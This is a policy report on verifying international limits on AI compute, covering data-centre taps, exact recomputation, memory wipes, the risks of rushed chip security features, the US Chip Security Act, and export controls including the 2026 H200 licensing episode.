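The auditing system has at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the system only if the clusters agree, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to build a processor that both sides trust, because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. The parts that both sides must trust are optical, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

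The inspectors can even repeat the computation on AI chips they don't trust. A small, simple computer gives those chips the inputs but not the answer that the operator recorded, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to the tap, where processors from both sides check each other's hashes.

Inspectors can save effort by checking a random sample of records. The arithmetic is the same as in Shavit's scheme for sampling chips. After 300 clean checks, inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 1% of the records are false, and after 3,000 that less than 0.1% are. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. However, 0.1% of the work is equivalent to the output of one chip at a site with 1,000 chips, and of 100 chips at a site with 100,000. Inspectors who want to limit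 the absolute amount of cheating therefore need more checks at larger sites.

### What could the taps miss?

Repeating a computation often gives a slightly different result. AI chips round their numbers, so the total depends on the order of addition, which varies with the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. If inspectors accept approximate matches, the operator can hide data in the differences.

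*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if the operator records these details, and that recording them doesn't have to slow the model down. The inspectors don't need the same type of chip, because software can imitate how several Nvidia chips round. The demonstration used a small model with 4 billion weights, and the software still needs to be made fast. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring the remaining uncertainty. The better an approved computation predicts each piece of output, the less hidden data that output can carry.

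A perfect match still wouldn't rule out extra work inside a unit. Some chips could answer users' questions while others secretly trained a model, and the operator could try to get the result out without using the monitored connection. Inspectors would need other equipment to prevent this.

Memory checks limit what a unit can store. The inspectors have the operator fill the memory with unpredictable data, and then they ask for the contents of random locations. The operator must answer within a time limit too short to recalculate the data or fetch them from another machine. If the inspectors' data fill nearly all the memory, the unit has no room for a hidden model or a half-finished training run.

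Power meters limit how much undeclared work the chips can do without being detected. Inspectors estimate how much electricity the declared work should have taken and compare this with the meter reading. A reading well above the estimate suggests undeclared work, although the estimate is difficult to make because some software uses the chips much more efficiently than other software.

Cameras and guards would watch for anyone who adds a second cable or replaces a tap. Cankaya considers them necessary because, in the near future, no seal or enclosure is likely to stop a state from tampering with the equipment. Sensors would also check for data leaving as radio signals or sound. Cankaya thinks that shielding, filters and jamming could keep such leaks below the kilobit-per-second range but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take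 about 250 years, but a password or the key idea behind a new algorithm could leak within seconds. The inspectors' computers in the auditing system handle the operator's secrets, so that system needs much stricter protection than the rest of the site.

### Can inspectors tell inference from training?

An agreement might ban training at most data centres but let them continue to serve users. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to check compliance without revealing confidential information. Inference is compartmentalized, meaning it consists of many small, separate computations, each of which needs only the finished model and one user's request. Each step of training, however, depends on what the model learned in all the previous steps. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the check while training a frontier model, even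 with an algorithm designed to cheat.

A simple estimate suggests that a large training run would exceed the limits for inference by a factor of a million or more. A request of a million tokens, which is long by current standards, contains about two megabytes of data. Training on a trillion tokens, which is few for a frontier model, uses a million times as much text and, for a model of the same size, about three million times as much compute, because training needs roughly three times as many operations per token. A cheater could try to split the run into pieces the size of one request, but would then have to save the training state between pieces. For a model with a trillion weights, that state is roughly 10 terabytes, or five million times as much data as the request.

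The margin is much smaller for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens uses only ten times as much text as the long request. Ansari also warns that distinguishing training from inference may become less useful, because models can increasingly gain ability by using more compute for each answer. The test would therefore be much better at preventing someone from building a new frontier model than at preventing improvements to an existing one.

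Inspectors also have to consider a state that combines monitored chips with hidden ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines this case and doubts that simple measures, such as unplugging the fast cables between racks, would slow training much. That fits the progress in training across distant sites. The post concludes that inspectors would have to do at least one of the following:

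- account for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- erase the memory every few minutes
- repeat computations so exactly that less than 0.01% of the output could carry hidden data

With current algorithms, any of these would probably make such training impractical, and finding a way around them would probably take at least a year. If AI systems were inventing new training methods by then, the delay could be much shorter. The post found no prototype that met any of the three requirements, but a later addition calls the first and last "probably workable".

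### What have the pilots found?

The clearest measurements are of how long it takes to erase memory. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, which are H100s with more memory. *Memory Wipes* estimates from these tests that erasing a server tray with the newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without its disks and over 24 hours with them. The disks are so slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. A test disk rated at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 while it filled up.

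Erasing everything except the disks takes 43 minutes. Doing this once a day would take up 3% of a server's time, which might be acceptable. Amodo Design plans to study data centres that keep the disks apart from the chips, which would avoid the slowest part, erasing the disks, but the rest would still take too long to repeat every few minutes.

The firm is also building a pilot that combines taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method that checks whether a model produced an output as claimed, while allowing for small rounding differences. The description gives no error rates or costs.

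Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot that tests monitoring equipment by attacking it. Lucid, a start-up, is fitting the equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to show where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will try to defeat it by faking the chips' signed reports, falsifying power readings, hiding network traffic and physically tampering with the servers. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and has agreed to let the results be published even if the system fails.

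The project is due to last 18 months. One target is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips, twice what the 95% requirement would allow. Lucid's check on which model is loaded relies on security hardware inside the H100, so it would not work on older chips without that hardware.

| Requirement | Best result or target so far |
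|---|---|
| Erase memory every few minutes | About 43 minutes without disks (estimate from tests) |
| Account for over 95% of computation or memory | Power-based estimate within 10% (Lucid's target) |
| Leave less than 0.01% of output for hidden data | Exact reproduction, shown on a small model |

Repeating computations exactly therefore looks the most promising, but most of the work of turning it into a secure system remains. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo Design's review of the field found significant progress on the algorithms. But the review rated the security of the auditing computers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track", and found that nobody had begun attacking a recomputation system to look for weaknesses.

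Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing system. They let the operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model's weights. Such proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. But inspectors need proofs only for a random sample. Cankaya calculates that in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips producing proofs all day could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. Longer requests would take more computation to prove, and researchers have not yet built proofs that reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

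### What would a working retrofit change?

If retrofitting works, verification depends much less on building new features into chips in time. Cankaya wants a retrofit that inspectors can deploy within weeks or months, once engineers have developed the equipment and factories can produce enough of it. An agreement signed before tamper-resistant chips arrive, perhaps around 2031, could then cover the hundreds of millions of H100-equivalents sold in the meantime, and a chip company that missed a design deadline would do much less harm.

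Retrofitting would also make the concentration of chipmaking less important. Taps could monitor Huawei's chips without any change to their design, although researchers would first have to learn to reproduce how those chips round numbers, as they have for some of Nvidia's. The Chinese and American governments would both still have to let in foreign equipment and guards. Taps can't find a hidden data centre, so verification would still depend on a good inventory of chips and on forbidden systems needing more compute than a cheater could hide.

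The biggest gap between the pilots and a working system is scale. Even if all of today's 50 million H100-equivalents were recent Blackwell chips, there would be about 20 million chips to monitor. Dividing them into units of 300 would create about 67,000 units, each with its own taps and physical security. Lucid is testing 16 chips. It says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and the need to prove that each is installed correctly.

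Sites permitted to train models would be even harder to verify. Their chips exchange far more data than chips doing inference, so inspectors would need either much faster taps or a single perimeter around the whole training cluster. An agreement could reduce this problem by limiting training to a few sites.

The cost is also uncertain. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. Nobody has yet built a complete system whose cost could be compared with these goals.

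No one knows how well such a system would resist a determined state, which could practise its attacks on a replica. The inspectors' main advantage is that a state cheating in secret has to avoid every layer of detection every time. Faulty equipment can also look like cheating. If the auditing systems checked several million computations a day and one in a million failed because of a hardware error, inspectors would face several false alarms every day. A cheater could blame a real violation on the same kind of error, so the parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

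## What can go wrong if verification hardware is rushed?

A flaw in a verification feature's circuits could end up in millions of chips before anyone notices, and engineers might be unable to repair it. If the feature only reports, unreliable reports would leave inspectors roughly where they were with legacy chips, but a flaw in a feature that can stop a chip from working might let an attacker shut down whole data centres. Governments can therefore introduce most reporting features early, but should test off-switches for much longer.

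### How one flaw spreads

Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Suppose researchers find a flaw a year after a chip goes on sale, and a corrected version takes another nine months. At the 2026 rate, customers would by then own about 10 million flawed chips. Firmware updates can fix or work around some flaws, but they can't replace a circuit. Ansari notes that if experts stop trusting an encryption method built into a chip's hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware.

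A flaw in a shared design is worse than scattered defects. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the feature fails on a random 1% of them. Inspectors can still rely on the other 99,000. Now suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the design has a flaw a cheater can use on every chip. The expected number of unreliable chips is still 1,000, but if the flaw exists, inspectors can't rely on any of the 100,000. Checking more chips wouldn't help, because they could all produce the same false reading.

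### Four kinds of harm

**False assurance.** Inspectors who trust a verification feature may cut back on site visits, and they may then accept a false report from it. The parties would then be worse off than without the feature.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a tracking feature to find the chips in sensitive government and military systems, or disable them. If chips also needed licences that expire, someone who disrupted the licensing service could stop every chip that depends on it, and someone who stole the service's signing key could keep forbidden chips running.

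**False alarms.** Suppose 2,000 of 20 million chips have been smuggled. A location check that catches 99% of the smuggled chips and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 22,000 alarms, of which only 9% would be genuine. This is manageable if an alarm leads to a phone call or a visit, but not if it automatically shuts down the chip or counts as a treaty violation.

After a public failure, governments and companies may lose trust and reject later schemes, including better ones. This harm is the hardest to measure, but there is a well-known example from the 1990s.

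### Three earlier failures

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen in with legal authorisation. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The National Security Agency designed the encryption method and kept it secret, but allowed five outside experts to examine it, and they found no serious weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in another part of the system. The check meant to guarantee police access was too weak, so a user could encrypt calls without letting the police listen in. Few people bought Clipper products, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996.

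The flaw probably wasn't the main reason, since companies and civil liberties groups had objected from the start to the government holding the keys. But the episode still affects the debate about AI chips. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, cited it in a blog post opposing kill switches and backdoors.

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 to create a protected area of the processor whose contents even the computer's owner couldn't read. Ansari calls its history "cautionary" because researchers repeatedly broke that protection. Intel released updates, but it dropped SGX from its new PC processors in 2021. Those PCs couldn't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs because the discs' copy protection depended on SGX. An agreement that relied on one company's security feature could likewise stop working on new hardware if the company dropped that feature.

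In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack on newer Intel and AMD security features that support remote attestation. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they obtained secret keys and produced false attestation reports that passed as genuine. They could also make work on Nvidia's AI chips appear protected when it was not. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the features to resist physical attacks of this kind. The owner of a data centre covered by a verification agreement could carry out such an attack.

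Intel did not appear to rush SGX, and SGX still had security flaws, so a slower schedule doesn't guarantee secure hardware. An agreement also has to keep working when the hardware has flaws that testing missed.

### How secure does the hardware have to be?

Ansari distinguishes three levels of adversary, which need different defences:

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | What the defence must achieve |
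|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding costs or rules | Changing firmware, disguising work | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded groups other than states | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States | Laboratory attacks on chips, sabotage during design or manufacture | Make sure that tampering leaves evidence |

Existing security features can in principle stop most attacks by companies. Physical attacks are harder to resist, and Ansari thinks some proposals underestimate the work. For example, Ansari thinks the 40,000 transistors per security block in Petrie's licensing design would be tight once engineers add protection against physical attacks. The chip should have room for larger blocks, since even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. The extra design and testing are a bigger burden, and engineers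 in a rush would be tempted to skip them.

A state's laboratories could probably break into any individual chip, but Ansari argues that they couldn't break into thousands at a reasonable cost. That is true only if each chip has its own key. A state would then have to extract 5,000 keys to fake the location of 5,000 registered chips. If all the chips shared a secret, breaking one might be enough. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it could put a backdoor in an entire production run.

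A tamper-evident chip only has to leave a mark that inspectors can find after a laboratory attack, whereas a tamper-proof chip has to stop the attack. Suppose a state tampers with 5,000 of its 100,000 declared chips. If tampering always leaves a mark, inspectors who examine 45 chips at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one marked chip. If tampering leaves a mark only half the time, they need to examine 91 for the same chance. Tamper-evident hardware can therefore be quite unreliable and still work, provided that inspectors can choose the chips themselves and every tampering method available to the state leaves a mark at least some of the time.

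Publishing the design would help rule out such a method, because outsiders could start looking for flaws before the factory makes any chips. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security blocks such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for their guarantee processor. Testing may also be getting faster. Ansari cites work in which automated tools rediscovered flaws in small secure processors that experts had found by hand. But inspectors would still have to cut open a random sample of finished chips and compare the circuits with the published design to check that the factory had followed it.

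### The Chip Security Act

A US law may soon test some of this in practice. The Chip Security Act would require AI chips sold abroad to have a way to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them to China or another restricted country. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and expected to release this year's text within days.

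The final wording may differ from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version that the Act's House sponsor proposed in June. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose between on-site audits, declarations by a trusted company that keeps control of the chips, location checks by signal delay, and other methods. It would not direct the department to require a kill switch or any location feature that needs new hardware. It also would not cover chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the deadlines would be:

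| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce first reviews stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require them | Up to 2 years after the review | December 2030 |

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mainly want to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, wants to be confident that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).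 Avellar adds that export controls are a chance to test methods that a later international agreement could use.

Nvidia's industry association had a stronger case when it called the tracking requirements untested than when it doubted that they were feasible. Under the June version, Commerce would have about five months between recommending a mechanism and requiring it. That may be enough time to test existing software in public, but it would be far too little for new chip hardware.

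The Center for Cybersecurity Policy was criticising an earlier Senate bill, which called for a study of ways to modify how chips function. The June version has Commerce examine whether stronger mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. That study is a sensible response to the fear of sabotage, but location data could still leak. Reber's warning about kill switches hardly applies to the June version, though it would apply to a later law that let the government turn chips off.

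Others think the Act is too slow. The 2025 U.S. Senate bill allowed 180 days for location verification, and the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, which would defeat tamper-evident hardware as well. Rehman also complains that the Act allows Commerce to keep a record of where exported chips are but doesn't require it. A compulsory record would help with a later inventory and would need no new hardware.

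The March version allowed for false alarms by giving companies a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they had to report a chip that failed a check. The June version keeps that allowance but lets Commerce decide whether to require reports. Without reports, a failed check might never lead to an investigation. Avellar suggests using location checks for initial detection, followed by a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

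### Which features are safe to ship early?

A feature is riskier if a software update can't repair its flaws or if its failure can stop the chip from working.

| Feature | What a failure could do | When to introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of serial numbers | Leave errors in the records | Now |
| Location checks in software | Hide a moved chip, raise false alarms or leak locations | Now, to trigger inspections |
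| Signed reports of firmware | Give false assurance | Now, alongside other evidence |
| New security circuits that only report | Give false assurance that no update can fix | After public testing of the design |
| Expiring licences and other off-switches | Shut down lawful work or let an attacker do so | After a long trial without shutdowns |

New reporting circuits are the hardest case. If they miss a design freeze, another generation of chips will go without them, while flawed circuits may leave those chips no easier to verify than legacy chips. Missing the freeze therefore seems worse than including a flawed circuit, as long as the circuits can't stop the chip or read its owner's data and inspectors keep using other methods. Companies could include the circuits in the next design even if tests haven't convinced everyone, and inspectors could give the reports little weight at first.

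Off-switches should be introduced more slowly than location reporting. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. If that requirement took effect quickly, chips would depend on licences before anyone had much experience with location reports.

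A trial could run the licensing system on real chips and record which ones it would have shut down, without stopping any. Even if the system made no mistakes in 300,000 licence renewals, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would wrongly refuse fewer than one in 100,000. With 20 million chips renewing every week, that could still mean up to 200 wrongful shutdowns a week.

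## Does control of the chip supply help reach an agreement both sides accept?

Control of the chip supply gives the United States something to trade for monitoring, but it can't replace Chinese consent. Chips are useful in bargaining only while China wants to buy them, and in 2026 the Chinese government kept out most of the American chips the country could have had. An agreement also needs monitoring equipment that both sides trust, and using the chip supply to pressure China makes that trust harder to build.

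### Refusal and consent

A government can impose export controls without the buyer's consent, by forbidding companies to sell a product abroad without a licence. Consent-based verification requires each side to admit the other's inspectors and believe what their devices show. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that satellites and spies can give a state a rough picture of another country's data centres but can't reliably show what the chips inside are computing. Verifying rules about what the chips compute therefore requires the inspected country to help prove its own compliance.

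| | Export control | Consent-based verification |
|---|---|---|
| Where concentration matters | Chipmaking, in countries willing to refuse sales | Chips and factories, at few enough sites for inspectors to cover |
| Who must agree | The supplier countries | Both rivals, and other countries that host many AI chips |
| What ends it | The buyer makes or smuggles enough chips, or a supplier resumes sales | Either side withdraws, or hidden compute becomes enough for a forbidden system |

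Supplier countries have to act together, because it achieves little for the United States to refuse sales if the Netherlands still sells chipmaking machines or South Korea still sells memory. Verification needs a different group of countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that American and Chinese developers both use a lot of compute in third countries, so an agreement between only the two governments would leave gaps.

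### How leverage could help

In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic supported the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan to license AI chip exports worldwide. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said that "the strategic window for export controls is now—not later". Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and thought controls would give the most leverage while Chinese chips were clearly worse. It estimated that by 2027, countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times as high. Anthropic wanted to use this window to secure an American lead rather than to prepare an agreement. The next month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

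In recommendations published in 2026, the Institute for Progress argues that a longer American lead in AI would give the government more time and a stronger position in talks. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and is about eight months ahead in what its models can do. Epoch AI's ownership figures roughly support the first estimate. The institute thinks stricter policies could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case, which would let American companies move compute from automated AI research to safety work.

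Two of its recommendations concern the supply chain. One is to pass the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend controls on the best DUV lithography machines to all of China. The administration would have to either persuade allied governments to impose the same controls or act alone. The other is for American chipmakers to keep track of their customers so that the Commerce Department can build a register of AI chips. The register would help with a baseline inventory even if the lead disappeared. But the institute's plan relies on the controls on chipmaking tools to keep almost all chip production with American companies. The register would miss Huawei's chips, because only the Chinese government could order Huawei to hand over its records.

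An eight-month lead is also short compared with the time needed to prepare. Registering chips and introducing existing location software would take about a year, and tamper-evident chips would not be widespread before 2032. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious work. Even a two-year lead would cover less than half of those five years, so the work would have to start well before the leader needed to slow down.

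The supplier could use its leverage more directly by selling chips in return for monitoring. AI chips suit such a deal because the world's stock grows so fast that a country must keep buying them or soon fall behind. The supplier could therefore make each year's deliveries depend on the previous year's inspections.

### How leverage could get in the way

A buyer has reason to distrust a monitoring feature that its rival designed, especially if the rival also uses the feature to enforce a sales ban. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about backdoors. The Institute for Progress concedes that American government involvement in verification research could lower other governments' confidence in the results. It says that several governments would ideally take part in the work or at least be able to observe it, but it considers speed more important. That seems reasonable for early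 research, which other countries can repeat, but it is much less reasonable for finished devices that the United States wants to install in Chinese data centres.

Refusing sales also gives buyers a reason to hide chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a growing smuggling trade that has allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets. Smuggling could leave many more chips out of an inventory than open sales would. If Chinese companies had openly bought five million H100-equivalents and inspectors later failed to find 1.5% of them, 75,000 would be missing, far fewer than the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. But open sales would also have erased much of the American lead, and a government planning to cheat could have hidden more than 1.5%.

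Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, through a cloud service. Rented chips are much better for inspectors than smuggled ones because they have a known owner, who measures each customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, warn that tighter cloud rules could push customers back towards buying hardware, including from smugglers.

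Chatham House objects more broadly that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model despite the export controls. But Anthropic noted that DeepSeek's founder has called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint, so the controls did have an effect. Better algorithms also reduce the number of hidden chips a cheater needs, so they are not a reason to choose verification over export controls.

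The criticism that American policy is inconsistent does more damage to the idea of trading chips for monitoring. Chatham House describes a government that dropped one set of controls and relaxed others while Congress pushed to tighten them. If the United States offered chips in return for inspections, the Chinese government would have to consider that a later president might stop the deliveries after American inspectors had already seen its data centres.

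An agreement that stops development while one side is ahead also preserves the gap. The longer the American lead, the more China would probably want in return for accepting a limit.

### What happened to the H200s?

American licensing in 2026 was a partial test of chips as a bargaining asset. On 13 January the Commerce Department began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse. Tang and Tran describe the conditions:

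- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments to China can't exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to American users.
- Exporters must check the buyers, restrict resale and disclose who will use the chips remotely.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the US Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's approvals included 75,000 chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The records run to May 2026 and list the chips as "Approved, not shipped".

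Most of the expected deliveries then stalled on the Chinese side. An American official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries under China's own import licences followed in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Later that month Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them to China and had no current plans to resume (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

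This suggests that the United States has less leverage than its share of chipmaking implies. The approved chips represented roughly as much compute as Huawei may produce in 2026, but the Chinese government still preferred to limit imports, even though Chinese companies wanted more chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that the government sometimes made companies buy Chinese chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

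The H200 offer was not a fair test of trading chips for inspections, though, because its conditions applied to exporters and their customers, and none required the Chinese government to admit inspectors. The H200 was also a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. An offer of newer chips without the tariff might have been more successful, but monitoring imported chips would still have missed all the chips Huawei made that year.

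The effect on visibility was mixed. Each licence names a buyer, and the chips' stop at an American laboratory is a good opportunity to record serial numbers. But Tang and Tran expect the conditions to be hard to audit once the chips are in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that Nvidia's applications used possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the licensing agency pressed staff to approve sales faster, which makes it less certain that they checked the buyers carefully.

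The published figures are inconsistent too. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue came from the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each chip would have sold for only $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia may have recorded some sales under other countries, or the number of chips may be wrong. Governments could check these explanations against licence and shipping records that outsiders don't have.

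### The new rule on remote access

On 19 November a new rule extended the controls to rented chips. It requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

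The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is a qualifying American company and the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Chinese companies now face limits from both the Chinese and American governments. Beijing wants most of the H200s to stay abroad, but 75,000 of them in a foreign data centre would exceed the American threshold a hundredfold. If Commerce grants licences, it will learn which foreign sites provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and that information would be valuable for an inventory. If it refuses most licences, some customers will probably look for less visible suppliers.

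They could also split their work between several cloud companies. The rule counts linked data centres together, but investigators first have to discover the link. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran noted that if a customer could divide a job between ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to examine many more ordinary customers.

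### Devices that both sides could trust

Harack and colleagues propose a two-part system for verifying compliance with rules on data-centre computing. Simple hardware installed in each data centre would do only a narrow verification task. A separate data centre, examined by both sides, could analyse confidential records without revealing them. They think such a system is possible within a few years, even if developers can split training between small sites and algorithms improve quickly.

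A jointly inspected device can protect both sides if the host country builds it and the inspectors choose which copies to use. The host knows that the device contains no foreign backdoor. The inspectors take some copies apart to check that it doesn't give false readings. Suppose the host delivers 100 copies and the inspectors dismantle 50 at random. If the host has tampered with five, and dismantling always reveals tampering, the inspectors have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If it has tampered with only one, the chance is 50%. A cheater who needs only one false device might take that risk, so important connections should have more than one device.

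The other approach is for each side to bring its own hardware. In the auditing system of Cankaya's retrofit, for example, the sides' computers must agree before a verdict leaves the site. But either side can then block a verdict by making its computer disagree. The agreement would have to specify what follows a disagreement, such as a repeat of the test on new hardware or a visit by inspectors.

The shared data centre needs a location both sides accept. If it were in a neutral country, each side would have to send confidential records abroad. If it were on one side's territory, the other would worry about tampering. A separate auditing system at each monitored site would avoid moving the records, but this would require many more systems and guards.

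Neither approach depends on American control of chipmaking. The monitoring devices don't need the most advanced chips, and China can probably make its own. Each side could use AI chips it already has for the larger auditing computers.

### Which window does each policy depend on?

Export controls work only while China lacks advanced chipmaking of its own, which could last into the 2030s. But the supplier governments can end them at any time, as the changes since 2025 show. The window for trading chips for monitoring is shorter, because China must be both unable to make enough chips and willing to import them. Its treatment of the H200 suggests that this window is partly closed. Tang and Tran add that stricter conditions can "compress the period of interdependence that gives those controls leverage" by giving the buyer another reason to prefer its own chips.

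Consent-based verification can outlast both, as long as hidden compute stays below the minimum dangerous compute. Export controls help if they keep chips out of China altogether, since a smaller stock leaves less to hide, but they do harm if they mainly push legal buyers to smugglers. The United States would therefore get the most lasting benefit from its leverage by trading chips for information that stays useful after China no longer needs the chips, such as Huawei's production records.

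## Do export controls and required chip security features speed up China's own chip industry?

US export controls have probably led China to put more money and effort into making its own AI chips, and they have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But controls on chipmaking tools have also limited what those chipmakers can produce. There is very little evidence on whether required security features also speed up China's chip industry. The best-known case, a dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, seems to have had more to do with Chinese industrial policy than with security features.

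Governments could shorten the window by using their control over chips. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would strengthen the economic case for a separate supply chain. Such a chain would be extremely hard to build, but it would eventually leave other governments less able to govern AI through compute. Chinese companies can also redesign products to avoid American parts, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives as one reason controls may weaken over time.

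### What would China have done anyway?

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools. In 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030, as Chan told Congress. That year it also created a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion, roughly 50% more than the first, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion (about $47 billion), roughly 70% more than the second. State investment grew somewhat faster after the 2022 controls, but it was already growing fast.

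ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* cited a December 2022 Reuters report that China was preparing a further support package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion). Officials had probably begun work on a package that large before the controls, though the controls may have made it larger.

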